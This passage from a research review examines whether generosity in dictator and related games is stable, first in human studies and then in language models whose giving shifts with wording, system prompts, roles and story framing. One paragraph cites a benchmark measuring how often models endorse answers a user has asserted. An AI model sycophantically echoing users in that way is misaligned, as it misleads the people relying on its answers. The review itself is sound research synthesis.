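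### When giving becomes cheaper or more expensive

People's choices are very consistent when only the cost of giving changes. In *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002), 176 economics students each made eight or eleven decisions about dividing tokens with a stranger. A token might be worth one point to the student and three to the stranger, or the other way round, and each point was worth 10 cents.

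The researchers looked for choices that contradict each other. Suppose a student has 75 tokens, each worth two points to her if she keeps it or one point to a stranger if she gives it away. She keeps 10, so she gets 20 points and the stranger gets 65. In another decision, she again has 75 tokens, but each is worth one point to her or two to the stranger. This time she keeps 65, so she gets 65 points and the stranger gets 20.

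In the first decision, she chose 20 points for herself and 65 for the stranger when she could have had 66 and left the stranger 42. In the second, she chose 65 for herself and 20 for the stranger when she could have had 21 and left 108. Each option she turned down would have given both people more than the one she chose in the other decision. No fixed ranking of payoffs in which more is better for each person can explain both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, the GARP in the title, rules out such contradictions.

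Only 18 of the 176 students made choices that contradicted each other, and only three did so seriously. The test was fairly demanding, since random choices would have contained contradictions 78% of the time with eight decisions and 95% of the time with eleven. The students differed a lot, though. Forty always kept everything, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them.

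So a student's giving was far from random. But every decision had the same wording and the same source of money, and nobody could take money from the other player. Andreoni and Miller expected preferences to shift with features such as anonymity and framing.

People look less consistent when experimenters vary the recipient's starting money. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) did this in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* and found that only 40% of dictators made choices that fit a concern for final payoffs alone. The share rose to 66% when the theory also allowed dictators to value the act of giving. The 40% isn't directly comparable with the 98% of students whose choices had no serious contradictions, because the two experiments used different tests.

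People's broad type may be more stable over time than a precise measure of their generosity. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* sorts people into three types by their social preferences and reports that people stayed in the same type over time. The types also helped predict what people did in other games. Estimating each person's preferences separately improved these predictions little or not at all, perhaps because much of the finer variation was noise.

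### Six years in a Vietnamese village

The longest of these studies, *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2012), compared four decisions by 196 households in the Mekong delta. Three concerned a village bridge. The fourth was a public good game, in which households could put money into a common pot that the experimenters doubled and shared among everyone.

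| Year | What households could contribute | Anonymous | Gave nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | Their own money, for a wooden bridge | No | 46% |
| 2009 | Part of a $20 windfall, for a concrete bridge | Yes | 2% |
| 2010 | Work on the road to the new bridge | No | 76% |
| 2011 | Part of a $10 windfall, in the public good game | Yes | 5% |

The setting mattered a lot, since almost every household gave when it had received a windfall. Yet households that gave more than others on one occasion also tended to give more on the other occasions. The six correlations between occasions ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, and the one between 2005 and 2011 was 0.20. After adjusting for use of the bridge, income, age and other differences, five of the six were between 0.19 and 0.42, but the one between 2010 and 2011 fell to 0.01.

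These correlations are modest. If contributions followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that a household in the top half on one occasion had about a 59% chance of being in the top half on another, compared with 50% with no correlation.

Carlsson and colleagues argue that the correlations are still large given how little a single decision reveals about a person. If half of a population never gives to charity and the other half gives 20% of the time, the correlation between two decisions is only 0.11, even though nobody switches groups.

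The highest correlation was between 2005 and 2010, when households gave their own money or labour and others knew what they had given. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to social pressure is also stable. If so, some person-by-setting effects are lasting traits too. For example, a household may consistently give only when its neighbours will find out.

None of the four decisions was a dictator game, and the households benefited from what they gave to. There is also evidence that generosity changes over much shorter periods. Carlsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Brosig and others (2007) in which the same people played dictator and public good games several times within a week. The participants became less generous over time, and only those who behaved selfishly were consistent.

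### From one game to another, and out of the door

People who are generous in one game also tend to be generous in others. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found this in 2014 among American workers on Mechanical Turk. The best evidence on whether this extends outside the laboratory comes from *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), a study of 363 people in London, mostly current and former students.

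Participants came in on three days of the same week. On the first, they said how often they had done things such as giving money to charity. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public good games. (In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return.)

On the third day, the participants did an unrelated task, collected £30 in cash and left. Outside, a research assistant made one of five requests to each of them. Of those asked to help carry two boxes downstairs, 88% agreed, and 70% of those asked to lend their phone did so. Among those asked for a donation, 58% gave when it was for a children's charity, 50% when it was for the laboratory's research fund, and 33% when it was for an environmental charity.

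Choices in the games were related to each other. Of the 24 pairs of game decisions that could be compared, 16 had a significant correlation, and three of these were above 0.4. (The published count of 32 out of 48 includes each pair twice.)

But people's decisions in the games barely predicted what they did outside them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between eight game decisions and six measures of behaviour, which were the five requests and all donations combined. The only significant correlation was between sending money in the trust game and giving to the children's charity (0.54), although about two would be expected by chance alone. Dictator-game giving was significantly but weakly correlated (below 0.2) with people's own reports of past good deeds.

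Only 44 to 73 people faced each request. If the true correlation between dictator-game giving and one of these behaviours were 0.2, a test on a group of this size would detect it only 25% to 40% of the time. Pooling the three donation groups gives about 180 people and raises the chance to about 77%. The result is good evidence against a strong link with donations, but it cannot rule out a weak one.

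The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier research and still concludes that the games do a "poor job" of explaining behaviour outside the laboratory.

A defender of the games could reply that nobody should expect them to predict who carries boxes. This is hard to settle because researchers rarely say in advance which behaviour a game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* that, without such a prediction, researchers can dismiss a missing correlation as irrelevant and explain any correlation they find with an analogy.

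Among 18 articles from leading economics journals that connected dictator games to life outside the laboratory, 39% mentioned political and social issues, 33% social and household interactions, and 28% charity. The donation requests in London were therefore a fair test of one common expectation among researchers, that dictator games relate to charitable giving, but they provide little evidence about the others.

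Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, found that a dictator game predicts donations much better if it includes elements of the real situation. This would be expected if person-by-setting effects are large, because people who react unusually to charity appeals will do so both in the game and when actually asked to donate. The game may therefore predict better because it measures how people respond to a particular kind of request, rather than because it measures their general generosity more accurately.

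### How much could measurement error hide?

Noise lowers all these correlations. Suppose 30% of the variation among people playing the same version comes from person effects, 20% from person-by-setting effects and 50% from noise. The correlation between single choices in two different versions is then 0.3, because only the person effects carry over. If people play the same version twice, the correlation, which is the reliability of a single choice, is 0.5, because the person-by-setting effects also repeat.

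The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

In this example, correcting for noise doubles the correlation from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. It stays below 1 because some people really do react differently to the two versions.

The correlation after correcting for measurement error depends heavily on how reliable each decision is. In the Vietnamese village, the correlation between decisions in 2005 and 2011 was 0.20. The corrected figure would be 0.40 if each decision had a reliability of 0.5, and 0.67 if each had a reliability of 0.3. The villagers made each decision only once, so we can't tell directly which figure is closer.

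Noise could also hide a real link in the London experiment. The correlation between people's underlying generosity in dictator games and their underlying willingness to donate might be 0.5, for example. If one dictator choice has a reliability of 0.5 and one response to a collector has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation would be only about 0.16. Even with 180 people, an experiment would fail to detect a correlation this small more than 40% of the time.

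Researchers can reduce noise by averaging many observations. If one choice has a reliability of 0.3, the average of seven such choices has a reliability of 7 × 0.3/(1 + 6 × 0.3) = 0.75. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) used this approach in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*. They recorded people's good deeds every day for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. Single choices correlated weakly with single good deeds, but the games predicted good deeds much better when more observations were averaged. Statistical corrections for the remaining error improved the predictions further.

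This is the best evidence here that the games measure something lasting, and it makes the London result look less damaging. But it concerns averages, so someone's dictator-game choices may predict her total good deeds over two weeks fairly well without predicting whether she will give to a collector on a particular afternoon.

In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) also averaged choices over several rounds with different payoffs, in three cooperation games. They found that earlier studies showed weak links partly because those studies did not average choices, though how much averaging matters differs between games.

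A comparable experiment on taking options would have the same adults play both versions several times, on different days and in random order. The children in El Salvador played each version only once. A child who moved down the ranking when she could take may have been unusually tempted by the recipient's tokens, or may have just chosen differently that time.

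## How much do language models give, and does neutral rewording matter?

A language model asked simply to divide some money often gives half, more than the human average of about 28%. But the amount depends on the model and on details of the prompt, including some that don't change the choice itself.

### An even split, with exceptions

Einwiller and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit separately, with eight versions of each, and used their ten neutral wordings with every version.

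Most of the models centred on an even split whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't give half, they usually gave more, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did.

DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split in all ten wordings. Gemini's answers changed a lot with small differences in phrasing. It also gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Gemini was more generous with larger sums, while people tend to give a smaller share of them.

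Einwiller and colleagues point out that changing the amount or unit isn't always a neutral rewording. Two of their units were litres of water and kilograms of rice, and someone could reasonably share water differently from dollars. Comparing "BTC" with "Bitcoin" is a better test because only the name changes.

The models were tested with an empty system prompt, three very short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the much longer prompts of four commercial chatbots. The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. The long prompts from DeepSeek and Grok each made several models clearly more generous, while Claude's had little effect. A company that writes general instructions for its chatbot may therefore change how the chatbot divides money without intending to.

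Einwiller and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about Llama and DeepSeek. They list Llama among the models that became more generous with DeepSeek's and Grok's system prompts, but then say the system prompt hardly changed its answers. They also describe DeepSeek as stable in all settings, although its own system prompt shifted its answers. They may have meant only changes in wording, amounts and units, which is what that passage discusses. Claude is the only model they consistently describe as stable.

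### When models score their own answers

If a model swapped the amounts kept and given when it converted its own answers into numbers, a gift of 30% would be recorded as 70%, but an even split would stay the same. The even splits are therefore the most trustworthy results, and the very large gifts are less certain. Weaker models may also make this mistake more often, which would look like a difference in generosity.

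Errors in processing the answers can produce striking false results. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o mini and a Claude Haiku model played a bluffing game under three descriptions meant to be equivalent. The first version of the paper reported that two of the descriptions eliminated bluffing, but this result came from a mistake in the analysis. The corrected figures still show large effects of wording, which differ between the two models.

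### Ten models and five stakes

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) provide the most detailed figures on giving, in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They asked ten models to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees (about $0.24 to $2,400), and prompted each model 300 times at each stake. Half the prompts said the participant already had 493 rupees, and the other half said she had none.

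Their prompt is far from neutral. They adapted it from the instructions for a 2011 ultimatum game experiment in northeast India, which the experimenters had worded to encourage low offers. The dictator version tells the model to respond as if it were human and states that giving the smallest possible amount will earn it the most money.

The table shows the average share each model gave. Two of the labels are uncertain, because the paper's list of technical model names shows GPT-5 where the text has GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.5 where the text has Opus 4.1.

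| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 46% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25% | 47% | 31% | 45% | 25% |
| GPT-5 or 5.1 | 46% | 39% | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 23% | 25% | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 21% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
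| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 14% | 12% | <1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5 | 5% | 10% | 1% | <1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These models differ much more than Einwiller's did. GPT-4 gave about half at every stake, and DeepSeek-R1 almost never gave anything. The older DeepSeek V3 nearly always split the money evenly in Einwiller's experiment, but we can't tell how much of the difference between V3 and R1 comes from the model and how much from the advice to keep the money.

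The study's human figures come from proposers in the 2011 ultimatum game, not from dictators. Those proposers offered 24%, 17%, 14% and 12% as the stakes rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. People usually give less as dictators than they offer as proposers, so human dictators with these instructions would probably have given less. Five of the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave more than the human proposers at all four of these stakes. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Opus gave less at all four.

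People offered a smaller share each time the stakes rose. None of the models did this in the dictator game, and some changed in ways that are hard to reconcile with a consistent attitude to money. GPT-5, for example, gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000.

Half of the models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, which is the opposite of what people do. Kimi K1.5 gave 35% on average as a dictator but offered only 5% as a proposer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish a game in which the other player can reject the offer from one in which she can't. But the ultimatum instructions also include a longer argument for low offers, based on the idea that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that followed the hints in its instructions could show the same pattern.

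### Repeating a sentence and changing the answer format

Polachek and colleagues also tested a second version of the ultimatum prompt. Both versions began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. The second repeated this instruction near the end, which added no information about the game.

The repeated sentence still made a large difference to some models. In a regression that also accounts for stakes and wealth, it raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30% of the sum, Opus's by 21% and GPT-4's by 15%. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers hardly changed. Sonnet 4.5 offered less with the repeated sentence, giving exactly 30% every time. Since people reading the 2011 instructions offered only 19% on average, the repeated sentence did not generally make the models more like people.

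The format of the answer can matter too. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in four games, including the dictator game. The models normally wrote down a number, but in another version they chose from a list of 21 amounts, for example $0 to $100 in steps of $5.

Each model made five kinds of decision, which gave 20 comparisons between the two formats. The average answer changed significantly in 11 of them (55%). This count doesn't measure the size of the changes, and even a tiny change can be statistically significant if a model gives the same answer nearly every time. The list also excludes amounts such as $33, though an even split was available in both versions.

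With the open format, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 of $100 in all 100 trials. The same version still gave 43% to 48% in Polachek and colleagues' study, where the instructions encouraged it to keep the money. So some models give fairly similar amounts under very different prompts. DeepSeek and Qwen also gave more than people did in Wang's experiment. Einwiller found Qwen more selfish than the other models, but most of the others gave half or more, so the two results for Qwen don't conflict.

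Wang and colleagues also gave the models a task like Andreoni and Miller's, with 25 decisions in which giving was sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that none of its choices contradict each other. Models that made one decision at a time scored between 0.97 and 1.00, at least as high as the averages in earlier human experiments. Putting all 25 decisions in one prompt lowered Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.76 and Qwen's from 0.99 to 0.89, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored at least 0.99 with either layout.

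### Is sensitivity to wording a trait of the model?

Some models may be generally easier to sway than others. If so, researchers could measure a model's sensitivity once and use the result in other settings. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) provides the best test of this idea.

They studied defaults, which are pre-filled answers that the model can change. In one of their two games, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token loses value as the group takes more. The researchers filled in an amount and described it in one of four ways. They then measured the probability that the model would choose that amount from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

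The table shows these probabilities for a default of 26 tokens, an amount that does not follow from any strategy for the game. It leaves out a seventh model, GPT-5.4 mini, because two of its four figures are missing.

| Model | "Pre-selected" | "Pre-filled" | "Shown by default" | "The system suggests" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
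| GPT-5.4 nano | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two wordings are not quite neutral, since one invites the model to choose whatever number it prefers and the other presents the default as a recommendation. The first two mean practically the same thing, that the value is already filled in and the model may change it. Yet between them, GPT-5.4's probability of choosing 26 rose from 27% to 88%, and Qwen's rose from 27% to 90%.

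Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that a default's influence depends more on the wording than on the model, but their figures don't clearly support this. In the game with the shared resource, the average influence of a default ranged from 42 to 70 percentage points across the four wordings, but under any single wording, the results for different models and defaults had a standard deviation of about 40 points. GPT-5.1 nearly always accepted the default of 26, and Llama never did.

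But Llama did follow some defaults. When the default was 18, the amount a self-interested player should take if the others do the same, Llama chose it at least 99% of the time with three of the wordings and never with the fourth. In the second game, players together had to contribute enough tokens to reach a target. Defaults in this game had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 or Gemma with any of the wordings, though both had responded strongly to defaults in the first game. So the models do differ, but a model that resists a default in one task may accept it in another.

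### Evidence that wording matters less

Rewording changed little in some experiments. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which players could also reward and punish each other. They then rewrote the technical instructions as a story about a community project, keeping the rules the same.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens with the original instructions and 18.8 with the story. o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions with the original instructions and 46% with the story. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the behaviour largely unchanged because o1-mini still cooperated much less than Llama.

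This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. In the story version, players read that their success depended on how well the group worked together. That would probably push contributions up, and Llama had hardly any room to contribute more. The 23-point fall for o1-mini is not small, but each model played the story version only once, so some of that fall may be chance.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) provides better evidence of stability. It measured the values that models express in their decisions about everyday scenarios, using five versions of each prompt. The results varied across the versions by only 2.5% of their average, compared with 9.3% when the models filled in a questionnaire about their values. But changes in individual decisions can cancel out when researchers combine many of them into one score, whereas a dictator game usually produces just one number.

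### Gains, losses and reasoning

Some of the largest effects of wording occur in choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, 600 people are in danger. The model can save 200 of them for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In the alternative wording, 400 people will die for certain if the model picks the safe option.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick on four scenarios of this kind. All six chose the safe option less often when the wording was about losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini to 79 for Llama.

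They also paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or switching between gains and losses. This changed the size of the gain-loss effect by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model. Given their small samples, chance could explain the 7-point change but not the 50-point one. So the exact wording affected both the models' choices and how strongly they seemed to react to the contrast between gains and losses.

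Models that reason before answering may be less sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no such models, but they cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and two colleagues, in which gain-loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. This makes sense for the scenario above, because working through the numbers can show that both wordings describe the same outcomes and that each option saves 200 people on average.

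It is less clear that reasoning would make giving more stable, because no calculation shows how much a dictator should give. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, yet repeating the instruction to respond as if it were human raised its ultimatum offers by about 8% of the sum. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose more consistently when they reasoned first, but that reasoning also made their decisions more sensitive to attempts to induce an emotion. One small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, gave more in a dictator game when the researchers steered it towards sadness.

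### Why a hundred answers to one prompt are not enough

Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees in all 300 trials and exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees in all 300 trials. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be off because of chance, is therefore zero for both stakes. A researcher who had tested only one stake would have had a precise figure but would not have known that the share given differed at the other.

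At 20,000 rupees, Sonnet gave an average of 35%. The reported standard error is what we would expect if half of the answers were 50% and half were 20%. Half of the prompts had a sentence mentioning the 493 rupees that the participant already had, so including it may have been enough to determine which answer Sonnet gave.

Asking the same question again shows only how much chance affects the answers to that question. To find out how much a model gives across many reasonable wordings, one has to sample wordings too. Suppose we use k wordings and collect n answers to each. If W is the standard deviation between the averages for different wordings and R is the standard deviation between answers to the same wording, the standard error of the overall average is

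√(W²/k + R²/(k × n))

Collecting more answers per wording reduces only the second term. The table shows the result for three ways of collecting 100 answers when W and R are both 10 percentage points.

| Wordings | Answers to each | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 points |

A researcher who uses only one wording can't estimate W. She would calculate a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 point, which is ten times too small. Setting the temperature to zero would make the problem worse, because the answers would vary less and the calculated standard error would shrink further.

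For example, *AfriSyCo* (2026) used three types of prompt to measure how much more often models endorse an answer after the user has asserted it. The increase was 42.5 percentage points with one type, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with the third. The average was 30.4, with an uncertainty range of 20.7 to 42.0 that accounts for variation between questions and between prompts. This range is still rough, because three types are a small sample of the prompts one could write.

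Einwiller's design, with ten wordings and ten answers to each, is much better than asking one question 100 times. But the same team wrote all ten wordings, so they may be more alike than the prompts that other researchers or users would write. The plots also combine all 100 answers, so they don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance. Reporting the average for each wording would distinguish a model that always gives half from one that gives everything in five wordings and nothing in the other five.

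Comparisons between models should also sample several wordings, because models that react differently to a phrase can switch ranks, like Ann and Cara in the two dictator games. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The tasks tested performance, so the result may not carry over to giving, but it is a good reason not to rank models by generosity from one prompt.

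Testing a single prompt is enough if the question is about that prompt. A company whose software always uses the same instructions can learn what it needs by testing those instructions repeatedly, at least until it changes the instructions or the model.

### Newer models

The models tested in these dictator games all date from 2025 or earlier, so they are older than the leading models of December 2026. There is little evidence on how much the newer models give.

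*BehaviorBench* includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its comparison of models across games measures how well they predict a person's dictator-game choice from what that person did in other games, not how much the models themselves would give. The newer models were not clearly better at predicting these choices. Opus 5 had an average error of 21.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 23.8, compared with 22.0 for the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

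*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) comes closer. Its models, which include Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to choose between giving and keeping in a short donation scenario. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried several wordings on each model and picked one that produced a mixture of the two choices, so the resulting rates of giving can't be used to compare the models' generosity. But this method could work only if the wording affected how often the models gave, which suggests that at least some newer models are sensitive to it too.

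## Do changes of role, story or options move models as they move people?

Some changes to a prompt go well beyond rewording by giving the model a different role, turning the game into another kind of story or adding options such as taking. People react strongly to these changes, and so do many models. But most experiments on models changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change the models reacted to.

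### Advising a player or being one

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model had to say what share of a pot one player should offer another. In one version, the model advised Player A, who makes the offer to Player B. In another, it was Player A. In a third, it divided the pot with the user.

The table shows average offers calculated from the published regressions for answers without a written justification. These regressions use about 120 answers per model.

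| Model | Advises Player A | Is Player A | Divides the pot with the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
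| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Three models recommended offering almost nothing but offered about half when they played as Player A themselves. At first sight, this suggests that they can identify the selfish choice but don't make it.

But the two prompts differ in the goal they mention as well as the role. The advice prompt ends with a reminder that Player A wants to get as many points as possible, while the other prompts don't mention any goal. Someone asked how to get the most points, and then what she would choose herself, may well give two different answers without becoming more generous. To test the role alone, researchers would have to put the reminder in both prompts or in neither.

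Cook and colleagues also suggest that models may make fair offers because their training rewards answers that users like. If so, one might expect models to be most generous when the user gets the money, but only Maverick was much more generous to the user. Both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered Player B.

### Did the models understand the game?

In this version of the dictator game, Player B can reject the offer, but Player A then keeps the whole pot. Unlike in the ultimatum game, rejection therefore never hurts Player A. A model that confuses the two games may offer half to avoid rejection.

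Some of the models' explanations suggest this confusion. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 described an offer of almost nothing as a bet that the other player would accept it. Both answers assume that Player A needs the offer to be accepted.

A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but its advice is also informative. If Player A wants as many points as possible, the only correct advice is to offer nothing. Five of the ten models recommended 6% or less. The other five recommended between 30% and 53%, so they either misunderstood the rules or ignored the goal. When these models offer half as Player A, we can't take that as a sign of fairness.

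Of the five models that gave good advice, Gemma 3 and Maverick also offered almost nothing as Player A, while Scout and the two Mistral Small models offered about half. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the three that offered half, but it is still possible, because offering very little is also good advice in an ultimatum game if one expects the other player to accept anything.

As a check, Cook and colleagues included a game in which Player A divides the pot into two parts and Player B picks one. All the models they report on divided the pot roughly in half. This is the right answer for both a selfish player and a fair one, but a model that always answers "half" would also pass the check.

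Leaving out the rejection would have been simpler. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* mentions it only in the ultimatum-game prompts. Wang and colleagues even state in their dictator prompt that the other player simply receives whatever the model chooses.

### The same payoffs as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as other situations, a technique they call masking. In one story, a currency trader can offer to sell a holding to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells the holding at full market price. A 30% discount costs the trader as much as offering Player B 30% of the pot, and the buyer gains as much as Player B would.

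The answers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero with this story, and also with one about selling yen left over from a trip to Japan. Cook and colleagues think the stories work partly by creating more distance between the players, and partly by making the models less likely to draw on training text about these games.

However, the trading prompt is a request for advice on what the trader *should* choose. Scout and Maverick had already recommended offering only 1% and 2% in the ordinary game, so the trading story could hardly have lowered their recommendations further. OLMo 2 is a better example because it recommended offering 53% in the ordinary game but a discount of no more than about 11% in the trading story.

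The story also changes what an offer of zero means. It leaves Player B with nothing in the ordinary game, but in the trading story the buyer pays the market price and gets something worth exactly that much. A trader who cares a lot about fairness could therefore choose zero without feeling guilty. The trader also owns the currency from the start, whereas nobody has an obvious claim to the pot in the ordinary game.

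People might well react the same way. Hoffman's quiz winners gave less when the game was presented as a sale, though that may have been partly because of the quiz itself. Since Cook and colleagues didn't test their trading story on people, we don't know whether the models reacted more strongly than people would.

There is also some evidence against the idea that social distance explains the change. In one version of the story about leftover yen, the buyer is the seller's best friend, and in the other he is an acquaintance. None of the five models in the published regressions recommended a significantly larger discount for the best friend. Phi 4 recommended a discount of more than 50% for both, which suggests it may not have understood the question. Asking for a written justification had a much larger effect on OLMo 2, lowering its recommended discount from 39% to 17%.

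Masking does not always make a model more selfish either. Gemma 3 offered nothing in all three versions of the ordinary game, but its answers averaged about 12% and 13% in two stories about a landlord who can lower a tenant's rent. In one of these stories, though, the tenant asks how big a reduction to expect, so the model's answer is a forecast rather than a choice.

### What the estimated preferences mean

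Cook and colleagues used Fehr and Schmidt's formula to estimate each model's inequality aversion. They measured payoffs as shares of the pot and added a random term, whose size λ (lambda) allows for variation between answers. They also swapped the two Greek letters, but this report keeps β as the weight on being ahead and α as the weight on being behind.

Estimates of β were between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and about 0.17 for Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied. Cook and colleagues cite average human values of about 0.4 and 0.5 for the two weights, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

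Taken literally, the eight high estimates mean that these models would throw money away just to be less far ahead, but the models never had that option.

In fact, the offers cannot determine β at all precisely. The formula has three unknown numbers, but the probabilities of the different offers depend on only two combinations of them:

(2β − 1)/λ for offers below half

(1 + 2α)/λ for offers above half

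A larger first number means that offers become rarer more quickly as they fall further below half, and a larger second number means the same for offers as they rise further above half. For Mistral Small 3.2, the estimates are roughly β = 2.3, α = 1.75 and λ = 0.3, which give 12 and 15. But β = 1.1, α = 0.25 and λ = 0.1 give the same two numbers and so predict exactly the same offers, even though β is less than half as large.

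A model that usually offers half must have a β above 1/2, so most of these models acted as if they disliked being ahead more than the average person does. The data don't show how much more.

Researchers could solve this problem by changing the price of giving. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes a version in which the other player gets four dollars for each dollar the model gives up. Giving up a dollar then shrinks the gap by five dollars instead of two, and the first combination becomes (5β − 1)/λ. Its value is 35 for the first set of numbers and 45 for the second, so the two sets no longer predict the same offers.

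Even a precise estimate might apply only to the prompt that produced it. With the published estimates for Mistral Small 3.2, the formula predicts an average offer of about 49%, which is close to the 51% the model offered as Player A but far from the 29% it offered the user. The formula contains only payoffs, which are the same in both versions, so it can match both averages only if the weights change with the description. The weights would then not be fixed preferences.

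Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent because the size of the pot hardly affected the offers. They were consistent in that respect, but several models' offers changed a lot with the role and the story.

Estimates of a model's preferences can carry over from one game to another, though. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from a model's choices in one game and used them to predict its choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model perfectly followed the preferences its instructions were meant to give it. Their accuracy depended on which game was used for the estimates. But these models had instructions to act as a particular persona, and such instructions may keep preferences steadier.

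### Models that may also take

There is more direct evidence on taking options. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 70B and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received extra money. In one version, the dictator could give away any part of the extra money. In the other, the dictator could also take money from the recipient. (Ma calls this a difference in framing, but it is a taking option.)

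Eight of the eleven models transferred a significantly smaller share when they could take. The two Gemma models and the smallest Phi model showed no significant change, and no model transferred significantly more. GPT-4o was among the eight, although it did not give significantly more to friends than to strangers.

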